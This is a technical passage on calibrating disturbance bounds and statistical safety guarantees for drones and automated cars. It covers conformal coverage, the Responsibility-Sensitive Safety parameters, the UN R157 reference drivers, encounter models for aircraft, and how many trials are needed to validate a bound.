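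The 52.23 per cent mostly reflects chance variation in the short trials, rather than bad calibration sets. With 10,000 samples, almost every calibration set gives a true coverage within 0.3 percentage points of the target, but a ten-second trial measures coverage over only 1,000 steps. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives the variance of observed coverage for independent errors as δ(1 − δ)(1/n + 1/m), with n calibration samples and m test samples. Here the short trial accounts for about 91 per cent of that variance. Even a bound whose true coverage was exactly at the target would fail about half the trials by chance.

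Another major reason for the corrected bound's near-perfect score is that Hoeffding's inequality is loose. An exact binomial calculation gives the same guarantee with a bound of about 1.64 m/s². Lee and colleagues acknowledge that tighter calibration rules could make the filter less conservative.

### How much the study establishes

The guarantee covers only a tenth of a second, with probability 0.8. Chaining it over one second gives a probability of staying safe of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The probability in the simulation would be nearer 0.47, because the corrected bound covers more than it has to, but even that falls to practically zero over a minute.

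With the study's settings, a violation caused by one step of braking at 8 m/s² takes h to about −0.06. At equal speeds, this means a gap 3 cm short of 20 m, not a collision, and the filter corrects it at the next step. In steady following, the worst-case bound would keep the gap only about 3 cm longer than the 2.10 m/s² bound, because the extra 5.90 m/s² of permitted acceleration applies only at a given speed and gap.

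These small numbers follow from the assumption that the lead car's acceleration is independent at each step. A simulated driver can brake for a hundredth of a second and accelerate in the next. Over one second these changes largely cancel, and the lead car's speed typically changes by about 0.07 m/s, whereas a real emergency stop at 8 m/s² would change it by 8 m/s in the same time.

Suppose both cars start as in the study, 20 m apart and travelling at 20 m/s, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. It travels 25 m, so the following car has 45 m in which to stop. But the following car can brake at no more than 2.94 m/s², so it needs 68 m and hits the stationary lead car at about 11.6 m/s. Raising the bound to 8 m/s² would not prevent this, because it adds only 3 cm to the gap. Unlike the drone's stopping formula, the safety function does not include the vehicle's braking limit.

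Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee "does not directly cover temporal dependence or distribution shift in lead-vehicle acceleration". They suggest using conformal methods for dependent data to address temporal dependence, and adaptive calibration to address distribution shift.

### What changes when errors depend on each other

The conformal rule can remain approximately valid when samples depend on one another. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) show that if the influence of past values fades over time, the rule loses coverage roughly in proportion to the number of samples that influence lasts, divided by the total number of samples. If gusts affect the drone's next five seconds, or 50 samples, and the engineer has 10,000 samples, the loss is about 0.5 percentage points. That is small compared with δ = 0.05 but far larger than a δ of one in a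 million. The result also applies only to the next single value, not jointly to the many values in a flight.

The chance of at least one exceedance in H steps is at most H times the chance per step, whether or not the steps are independent. In the cruise-control study, this bound is 0.22, only slightly above the 0.2 obtained by assuming independence and multiplying probabilities. However, it is an average over all the moments at which the horizon might begin, most of them uneventful, so it is not a useful guide once the brake lights ahead have come on.

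Dependence that clusters exceedances in time also makes the affected flights rarer but more dangerous. If exceedances occur independently in 0.1 per cent of the drone's steps, 45 per cent of one-minute flights contain at least one, as calculated earlier. If they come in one-second gusts instead, only about 6 per cent of flights contain a gust, but each gust lasts longer than the 0.8 s the drone needs for an emergency stop from 2 m/s.

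Correlation between errors also makes it harder to tell whether a bound is working. Zhai and colleagues give the example of electricity demand forecasts that should cover 90 per cent of outcomes but cover only 85 per cent in the next test period. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test samples, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points if errors are independent, so a five-point shortfall would be strong evidence of a fault. If misses have a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive samples, fading steadily as samples get further apart, the standard error is 5.8 points and the shortfall could easily be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues estimate the right standard error by comparing coverage across successive blocks of data. They also show that the usual normal approximation can fail when errors stay correlated over very long periods.

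### Ways to weaken the independence assumption

One solution is to treat a whole run as a single sample. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* does this for the error in an estimated state. It scores each of 500 simulated five-second runs by its largest error, and the conformal rule sets the bound at the 476th smallest score to cover 95 per cent of new runs. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, provided that the runs are exchangeable. The bound affects the filter, which can affect the errors, so the procedure repeats the calibration until the bound settles. Coverage is again an average over calibration sets.

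This removes the most doubtful assumption but needs a lot of data. With 500 runs, the rule cannot support a level above 99.8 per cent. An hour contains 720 five-second runs, so a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound in each run gives no useful guarantee for the hour.

A sliding window uses only recent data, so the bound can follow changing conditions. A thousand times a second, the robot-arm controller in *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* recalculates its limit on the disturbance's rate of change as the 90 per cent quantile of the latest measured rates. In the invisible-wall experiment described earlier, this updated limit was less conservative than fixed limits at the 90 and 100 per cent levels.

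The proof assumes exchangeable data, which is doubtful for measurements taken a millisecond apart. At that frequency, a 90 per cent level also allows the limit to be exceeded about a hundred times a second. The disturbance observer's error depends on the rates over many recent steps, so a 90 per cent chance that the limit holds now does not guarantee a 90 per cent chance that the error bound holds. The experiment is good evidence that the method works on that arm, but the 90 per cent figure is not the probability that the arm stays safe for a whole task.

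Adaptive calibration corrects the level after each success or failure. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use the rule

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ),

where α is the target failure rate, αₖ is the rate used to calculate the current bound, η is a step size, and eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next bound more cautious, and a run of successes slowly relaxes it. (Similar updates can adjust a filter's switching threshold instead.) Over K steps, the share of misses is at most α + (α₀ + η)/(Kη), where α₀ is the starting value. This needs no assumption about independence.

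The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, so the misses may all occur when safety depends on the bound. With α = α₀ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, six misses in a row, which span most of the drone's emergency stop, push αₖ below zero. The rule then requires an infinite bound, which no controller can satisfy.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a wheeled robot and a quadrotor using the adaptive bound avoided an obstacle in all 100 runs under each of three kinds of noise. Without the bound, the wheeled robot never succeeded and the quadrotor succeeded in 40 to 45 per cent of runs. One kind of noise was meant to vary over time, but at every step it was drawn from one of two distributions picked at random, so the steps were still independent. The simulations therefore did not test the method on lasting gusts or a lasting change in conditions.

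Sample-based barrier certificates skip the bound altogether. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, search for a barrier function that satisfies its condition for every sampled disturbance. If the function is linear in its m unknown coefficients, the number of samples needed for a failure probability of δ per step, with confidence 1 − β, is

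N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + m).

A polynomial of degree 4 in two state variables has 15 coefficients, so it needs 4,382 samples for δ = 0.01 and 99.9 per cent confidence. The guaranteed probability over k steps is (1 − δ)^k, or 0.951 for five steps. The cruise-control study divides the confidence among the steps, but that is unnecessary here because the same certificate covers them all.

The advantage is a larger safe set. In one example, the certified set filled about 65 per cent of the permitted region, compared with 45 per cent for a worst-case method. In a predator-prey model, the worst-case method found no safe set, while the sample-based one certified up to 74 per cent of the region at δ = 0.1. For a jet engine model, the sample-based method found no safe set even at δ = 0.99. Wu and colleagues' method still assumes independent disturbances, so it relaxes the worst-case assumption but does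 not solve the problem of real braking or gusts.

### Choosing ε from a tolerable accident rate

The value of ε should come from the accident rate that the operator or regulator is willing to accept. If that rate is R accidents an hour and the horizon is T hours, then

ε = 1 − e^(−RT), or about RT when this is small.

For comparison, ε = 0.2 over a tenth of a second corresponds to about 8,000 violations an hour. Lee and colleagues chose this value to test a method, and no operator would accept it if a violation meant a crash.

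Suppose the drone's operator accepts one crash caused by an excessive disturbance per 10,000 flight hours. The permitted probability of exceeding the bound depends on what the engineer counts. The table's values hold if every exceedance causes a crash and the drone makes one emergency stop per ten flight hours.

| Unit | Number per hour | Permitted probability per unit | Independent samples needed for average coverage |
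|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.1 s | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 360 million |
| Half-hour flight | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| Emergency stop | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Every row amounts to 10,000 hours of ordinary flying. Without an assumption about the tail of the distribution, an engineer needs at least 10,000 hours of observation to show that an event is rarer than once in 10,000 hours. The choice of unit doesn't change this, but a test team can stage emergency stops instead of waiting for them. A thousand might take a few weeks, though they count only if the wind and load resemble those in real emergencies.

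Treating each whole stop as one sample also handles dependence between disturbances during the manoeuvre. For a stop from speed v over distance d, the engineer can calculate the constant disturbance that would have produced the same distance, a − v²/(2d). With a = 4 m/s², a stop from 2 m/s that takes 0.8 m gives 1.5 m/s², however the gusts were distributed within it. With 999 stops, the largest of these values is the bound for average coverage at ε = 0.001. To have 95 per cent confidence that the bound from the particular set of stops in use will be exceeded with probability at most ε, the engineer needs the largest value from 2,995 stops by the exact calculation, whereas Hoeffding's correction would require about 1.5 million stops.

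The engineer can allow a larger probability if some exceedances are harmless. If only one in ten causes a crash, the permitted probability per stop rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and average coverage needs 99 stops instead of 999. The engineer needs separate evidence for that fraction, gathered in conditions like those in which exceedances occur. For example, a gust that exceeds the bound beside a tall building may also last longer, which would make a crash more likely.

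The resulting bound must still be below the 2 m/s² that the drone can withstand in its task. If the recorded stops give a bound of 2.3 m/s², the engineer could bring it under the limit by raising ε, but that changes the accident rate the operator agreed to, so the operator has to decide whether to do it.

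## Setting assumptions about drivers, pilots and pedestrians

A machine that shares space with people needs a certificate that also covers what those people may do. A bound set by the worst that physics allows, as with wind, would include behavior far more extreme than what people normally do. In the worst case, the example drone needs 0.8 s to stop from 2 m/s. A pedestrian walking at 1 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, but one sprinting at 6 m/s covers 4.8 m. A worst-case certificate would therefore rule out landing with anyone within about 5 m of the drone.

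Assuming that other drivers may do anything physically possible rules out driving altogether. Two cars 2 m wide in the middle of neighbouring 3 m lanes are 1 m apart, and a driver who swerves towards the other car at 4 m/s² closes that gap in 0.7 s. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road, which can do nothing to guarantee its safety, and write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

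People also react to the controller, unlike the wind beside a building, which is much the same however a drone brakes. Drivers move into a gap that an automated car leaves open, and pedestrians may step out in front of a car they expect to stop. Changing the controller can therefore make an assumption about people false.

### A reasonable worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, start from the legal duty of care. Human drivers could not drive if they had to allow for every possible action of others, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns these assumptions into numbers. For two cars in one lane, RSS assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than b_lead. The following car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and must then brake at b_own or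 more. If the cars travel at v and v_lead, the following car needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v_lead²/(2b_lead),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance that the following car travels before it stops, and the last is the lead car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The following car takes 1 s to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 30 + 1 + 128 = 159 m before it stops. The required gap depends on how hard the lead car might brake. The last column gives the resulting lane capacity if every car is 5 m long and keeps this gap.

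| Hardest braking assumed for the lead car (m/s²) | Its stopping distance (m) | Required gap (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75 | 84 | 1,210 |
| 8 | 56 | 103 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 114 | 910 |
| No limit | 0 | 159 | 660 |

The gap grows more slowly as the assumption gets more cautious, because the lead car's stopping distance cannot fall below zero. The opposite was true for the drone, where a larger D eventually left no safe set. The following car's braking matters more here. If its brakes are guaranteed to deliver only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the gap in the second row rises from 103 to 145 m.

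The proof that the following car never hits the lead car starts from the fact that a collision can only happen after the gap has fallen below d. At the moment the gap falls below d, it is still just large enough for the prescribed response, so the following car either restores the safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies the next time the gap falls below d. With several cars nearby, the controller calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

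If the lead car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. Suppose the engineer assumed 6 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². A following car that accelerates for the whole one-second response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 19 m more than it has to stop, and hits the stationary lead car at about 12 m/s. But a car that holds its speed for that second and then brakes at 5 m/s² stops with 20 m to spare.

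One objection to RSS is that it guarantees only that a car won't be to blame for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can rule out crashes that others cause, but reply that there would be no crashes if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another.

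*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the RSS formula for following distance needs the actual braking ability of both cars, which depends on the road surface and is uncertain. A situation can also become unsafe while every car obeys the rules. For example, if the lead car reaches dry road while the following car is still on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², the required gap increases from 103 to 231 m. The paper proposes a revised distance equation that covers some cases the original analysis did not.

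### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. Until regulators do, software developers have to choose. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from the documentation for an open RSS software library, suggests response times of 1 s for the automated car and 2 s for everyone else, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking between 4 and 8 m/s². The braking values are a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and doubts whether the assumed maximum can be set any lower. In the example above, assuming 12 m/s² instead of 8 would add 19 m to the gap.

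Intel's value for sideways movement has a weaker basis. A car in the middle of a 3 m lane has 0.5 m on each side. If a driver may drift sideways with an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for the 2 s response time and then straightens up at 0.8 m/s², the car moves 0.4 m and then another 0.1 m, which is exactly the space available. Intel says that higher acceleration values are not possible under these constraints. The value therefore comes from the lane width, not from observations of how people steer, just as a safety factor might be chosen to match what the drone can withstand.

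IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists what a developer has to make assumptions about. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about foreseeable behaviour for a set of driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of pedestrians beside a road. A developer could assume that they might jump into the road at any moment, or could use experience to judge what is reasonably foreseeable. The standard does not depend on any particular safety model, so it applies to RSS and to competing models.

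IEEE 2846 leaves the choice of values to developers. A companion recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to choose values for a scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and validate them by examining how they affect the safety model's behaviour. IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A claim of conformity with IEEE 2846 shows an assessor that the developer considered the right list of behaviours, but the assessor still needs to check the evidence for each value.

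### What recorded traffic shows

The most common complaint about RSS is that it slows traffic. Intel describes a German custom of keeping a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 54 m at 108 km/h. At that speed, a lane carries about 1,830 cars an hour with 54 m gaps, but 1,000 with the RSS gap of 103 m. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) also say that the long following distances under RSS reduce traffic efficiency. Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, report that most simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow.

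*Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers, replies that RSS has to allow agile driving as well as prevent crashes, since overly defensive driving would block traffic. On this view, the complaint is about particular parameter values, not the method. The formula partly supports this. If the automated car is guaranteed not to accelerate during its response and then to brake at 5.6 m/s², the German gap of 54 m is enough even if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The engineer can test both conditions on the car itself, whereas a milder assumption about other drivers is much harder to support.

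In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extracted 6,146 car-following episodes, including 223 near-crashes, from recordings of drivers in Shanghai. They found the original responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) model too conservative, so they replaced its maximum acceleration during the response with the car's acceleration at the previous time step (or zero if it was braking) and added a minimum gap for stationary cars. The modified version gave higher average speeds and smaller gaps than the original.

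RSS also improved safety compared with the human drivers, reducing the severity of at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes. The study also measured the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if both kept their speeds. For most of the near-crashes, the average minimum time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 s with one controller using the modified RSS and from 1.53 to 3.44 s with another.

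Intel considered a similar change and decided against it. A car may speed up without being commanded to, for instance on a downhill slope, and the safety software would have to account for this. If RSS becomes a legal rule, the gap must also be the same whatever the car's planned motion, because other drivers cannot see the plan. The Shanghai results show that the change can work in ordinary following, but it still requires a guarantee that the car won't accelerate unexpectedly.

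The choice of recordings also affects the calibration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai recordings in which the time to collision fell below 3 s. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) combined safe and safety-critical data to avoid depending on many near-crashes. Ordinary driving contains little hard braking, so a braking limit fitted to it could be far too low. A limit fitted only to near-crashes describes emergencies better but does not show how often they occur.

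Designers can also use recorded behaviour to replace a fixed limit with a distribution. Human drivers routinely bend the rules on speed and safe distance, so Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) used recordings from the self-driving company Waymo to measure how closely drivers follow them. But common behaviour is not always acceptable. If many drivers leave too little distance, an automated car should expect this from them but not necessarily do the same.

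### What UN Regulation 157 fixes

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without driver input on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version applied only up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the text reproduced by Lexploria requires a minimum gap of 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, to the car ahead. If the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the other values from the example above stay the same, RSS would require 44 m.

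The current version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and must anticipate risks such as cars cutting in. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements up to June 2025, on matters such as data recording, restarting the system and where it may change lanes.

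An annex to the regulation gives two models of a competent and careful driver as guidance for deciding which cut-ins are preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how each responds. In the first model, the driver starts to notice a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to begin braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s. The braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 s. In the second model, the driver predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s². The regulation gives no sources or reasons for the first model's values, though a report by Japanese car makers provides some background.

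A fixed delay is a poor description of a careful driver. Suppose a car 2 m wide starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane and moves sideways at 0.5 m/s. When the first model is ready to brake, the car is 0.2 m over the line. If the car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s instead, it is 1.35 m over by then, because the model takes as long to respond to an abrupt cut-in as to a gentle one.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in the United States in which another car cut in. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

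| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a response | 34 | 38 |
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes involved cars that moved sideways relatively fast. A regulator who used the first model as the standard could therefore approve a system that crashes where ordinary drivers do not. The second model might be too strict, since it sometimes braked for small movements within the neighbouring lane.

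The comparison favours the human drivers somewhat, because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash. But only 3 of the 685 events in the team's initial pool were crashes, so this probably doesn't explain the result. The sample is small and leaves out drivers who steered away instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement, including some measure of urgency, and that developers should validate them on crashes and near-crashes as well as everyday driving.

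Newer rules specify fewer numbers. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). When the drafts came before the forum in March, a representative of Japan explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs). The manufacturer therefore has to choose and defend most of the assumptions about other road users.

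### Statistical encounter models for aircraft

Aviation engineers often describe other pilots' behaviour with a probability distribution instead of a limit. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an impending collision and advise how to avoid it. MGHPCC's *ACAS X a family of next generation collision avoidance systems* lists versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small unmanned aircraft. Engineers optimise such a system's advice against a probabilistic model, then test the system in simulated encounters.

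The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, which describes how two aircraft approach each other and how they accelerate during the encounter. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, 2008) builds one from nine months of data from more than 120 US radar sensors. Simulating random encounters from the model with and without the collision avoidance system gives an estimate of how much the system reduces the risk. Kochenderfer's model covers aircraft with transponders, which transmit their identity and altitude. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers encounters with aircraft that may not be in contact with air traffic control.

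In aviation, specialists at a research laboratory use measurements to estimate the parameters for the whole industry. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires rigorous safety studies of collision avoidance systems. A shared model makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose convenient assumptions about other pilots. The RSS parameters for road traffic are not based on a comparable shared model.

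The proof's result is an average over all the encounters in the model, not a guarantee for each one, so a pilot who does something unusual does not invalidate it. The result can be wrong, however, if the model leaves out a dangerous manoeuvre or makes it too rare. If a manoeuvre never appears in 100,000 recorded encounters, it could still occur in up to 3 of every 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. MGHPCC says that ACAS X has flown billions of virtual test hours. Those simulated hours reduce the random error in the estimated risk but add no information about pilots, which has to come from recordings.

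Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to simulation as evidence that self-driving cars are safe. They argue that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving itself. This objection applies less to encounter models, because they describe only the short period when two aircraft are close and usually involve few participants. But the data must still match the intended use. According to Airspace Encounter Models, a software project that develops these models, unmanned aircraft raise new questions because they fly lower and interact with other kinds of service providers and users. Radar recordings of airliners would be of little use for modelling the traffic around the example drone.

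### Predictions that widen when a person stops fitting them

A robot can also start with a narrow prediction of what a person will do and widen it if the person does something else. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this method for a small drone flying around someone who is walking. The drone assumes that the person is heading for a known place and prefers short routes. The probability of each possible step u is proportional to

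e^(βQ(u)),

where Q(u) is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal. The number β expresses how far the drone trusts this model. If β is zero, every step is equally likely, and if β is large, the person almost always takes the most direct step.

Suppose the person can either walk straight on or step aside, which would make the route 0.5 m longer. The probability that they step aside is 0.7 per cent with β = 10 and 49 per cent with β = 0.05. The drone rejects any position where the probability of a collision exceeds 1 per cent, so with β fixed at 10 it could fly through the space the person would step into.

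The drone instead updates the probability of each value of β after every step it observes. If both values start at 50 per cent and the person steps aside once, the probability that β = 10 falls to 1.3 per cent. The predicted chance of another step aside then rises from 25 to 49 per cent, and the drone keeps clear. β = 10 becomes the more likely value only after seven direct steps in a row. The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually gives old observations less weight.

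The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When the people walked directly to a known goal, adapting β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When they walked to an unknown goal, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. These results suggest that widening the prediction only when necessary can make a drone less conservative without making it less safe, at least with one person in a small room.

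The designers choose the walking model and the 1 per cent threshold, while the drone estimates β by watching the particular person. This makes the method more responsive than a fixed limit, but it can respond to a deviation only after it has begun. If a person walks predictably for a minute and then lunges towards the drone, the danger is greatest when the drone's confidence in its prediction is highest. The gap required by RSS, by contrast, already allows for the first moment of hard braking.

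The 1 per cent threshold applies to the collision probability at each moment, not to the risk of a whole flight. To save computing time, the drone uses the highest probability at any single moment as its estimate for the entire path. If ten moments each had an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but argue that independence is unrealistic because a person's positions at successive moments are closely related, and that the drone can replan as the risk rises.

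Widening predictions can also work with neural networks. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) takes a network that predicts a person's actions as a normal distribution and increases the variance when confidence in the network falls. Quadrupling the variance, for example, doubles the width of the range that contains 95 per cent of the predicted actions.

### When people react to the controller

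The replayed pedestrians could not react to the drone, and the drone's model also assumes that real ones will not. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues defend this assumption as cautious, because people who try to avoid the drone make a collision less likely. That is true if they move out of its way, but a startled pedestrian may step to the same side as the drone, as two people who meet in a corridor often do. In the tests of the UN reference drivers, the car that cut in also followed its recorded path whatever the braking car did.

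A large following distance can prompt other drivers to cut in. If another car moves into the middle of a 103 m gap, the automated car is left with 49 m and has to slow down. Driving 2 m/s slower than the traffic, it needs 27 s to reopen the gap, and by then another car may have moved in. A more cautious assumption about braking requires a larger gap and can therefore lead to more cut-ins. Recordings of human drivers, who leave smaller gaps, do not show how many cut-ins to expect.

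Data on how people behave, like the drone's model errors, depend on the controller that was running when the data were collected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy. They then change the policy, and on rare occasions the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include this reaction, because nobody had seen it when the engineers validated the simulator.

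One response is to model how drivers react to one another. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) does this in a traffic simulation, which it uses to tune an automated car's controller. In one example with 20 cars, the tuning maximises a weighted sum of average speed and a penalty for breaking safety constraints. The user chooses the weights, so the result depends on how much safety they will give up for speed. How well the result applies to real traffic depends on whether real drivers reason as the simulated ones do, which needs separate evidence.

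Another response is to make the car easier for people to anticipate. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 covers what other road users may reasonably do. The paper adds a measure of what they may reasonably expect from the automated car. Braking suddenly for a small movement in the next lane, as the second UN reference driver does, could surprise the driver behind even if it satisfies every assumption about the car in front.

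Cars can also negotiate right of way instead of only predicting each other's actions. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) has vehicles agree on who has the right of way before a lane change. In the paper's analysis and simulations, more lane changes succeeded than under RSS, without reducing safety. Such an agreement supports the assumption that the other car will take a particular action, but the certificate then also assumes that the other car interpreted the agreement correctly and will follow it.

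## Testing the assumptions before deployment

A bound that fits the existing data may still fail on the next flight, so before deployment the engineer should try to prove it wrong with data that were not used to choose it. The engineer first freezes the controller, filter, model and bound, then writes down the number of trials and what counts as an exceedance. Recording these in advance makes it harder to explain away a gust that exceeds the bound.

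### Choosing the test data

The test data should cover the operating domain. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines this domain as the assumptions under which the filter's safety check is valid, including the dynamics, the disturbance set and a given perception system. By that definition, a new camera takes the drone outside the tested domain, as a stronger wind does. The drone's tests should include the strongest permitted wind, the heaviest load, a nearly empty battery, the airflow beside buildings, and combinations of these.

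A test that leaves out a single manoeuvre can fail to reveal that a bound is too small. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* used 500 samples of random cruising in a cruise-control simulation to set a bound on the error of a one-step prediction. The bound covered 97 per cent of new cruising samples. In 120 further episodes of 500 steps, the car ahead braked and accelerated, and the error exceeded the bound at least once in every episode. The prediction assumes that the lead car keeps its speed, but braking at 4 m/s² changes that speed by 0.4 m/s in one step, and the bound allowed an error of only about 0.09. Over the first 100 steps, 57 of the 120 episodes stayed within the bound, probably because the lead car did not brake until later in half of the episodes.

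The data should also excite the system, meaning that the commands and motion vary enough to expose the model's errors. For example, if a drone is heavier than modelled, the error in a hover looks just like a steady downdraught. Only hard braking reveals that the error grows with thrust.

*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for excitation by putting the recorded states and inputs into a matrix, with one column per sample, and requiring its rank to equal the number of state variables plus the number of inputs. For the drone, the required rank is three (height, speed and thrust). If the drone only hovers at one height with constant thrust, the rank is one, and the effects of the three variables cannot be separated from the data. This check is only a minimum requirement, because small movements can pass it without coming near full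 thrust.

### Holding out whole runs

The engineer fits the bound to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Splitting individual samples at random makes this test too easy. Suppose a drone met a five-second downdraught of 2.3 m/s² on one of ten flights, while the disturbances on the other flights stayed below 1.5 m/s². The downdraught produces 50 samples, and a random split puts some of them in both parts of the data. The fitted bound is then about 2.3 m/s² and passes the test, even though the drone has met a downdraught that strong only once.

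Holding out one whole flight at a time is more informative. If the bound is the largest disturbance in the other nine flights, exactly one of the ten tests must fail, because one flight contains the largest disturbance overall. Since that failure is guaranteed, the useful result is how far the disturbance exceeds the bound. An excess of 0.02 m/s² suggests that more flights would barely change the bound, while an excess of 0.8 m/s² suggests that the next flight could also exceed it by a large amount.

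The choice of held-out data depends on where the certificate has to apply. Holding out individual flights is enough if the certificate only has to cover more flights at a known site, but the engineer should hold out whole sites or days if it has to cover new sites or new weather. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) similarly calibrates its sets on whole trajectories that it did not use for training.

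Modares and colleagues tested a bound this way on a one-tenth-scale car-like robot, using motion capture to measure its position and heading. They fitted the model and disturbance set to 261 samples from three runs, taken ten times a second, and tested the result on a separate run.

| Target coverage | Coverage on the held-out run |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 98.2% |

They report that a bound from a single run was over-optimistic and did not generalise, so they needed several runs to capture the variation between runs. They also conclude that the pooled bound met its guarantee, although the last figure is slightly below its target. That shortfall is only weak evidence against the guarantee. The percentages would fit a run of about 55 samples with one miss at the highest target, and a bound with a true coverage of 99 per cent would miss at least once in 55 samples about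 42 per cent of the time. But one miss in 55 is also compatible with a miss rate of up to 8 per cent. The three fitting runs total 26 seconds of driving, so the study is better evidence about variation between runs than about other floors or loads.

### How many trials without a violation

Suppose that the chance of an exceedance in one trial is really ε or more. The chance that n independent trials all pass is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the engineer wants such a bad bound to pass with a probability of at most β, the number of trials must be

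n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (ε = 0.001, β = 0.05) takes 2,995 trials. Showing a rate below 0.01 per cent takes about ten times as many.

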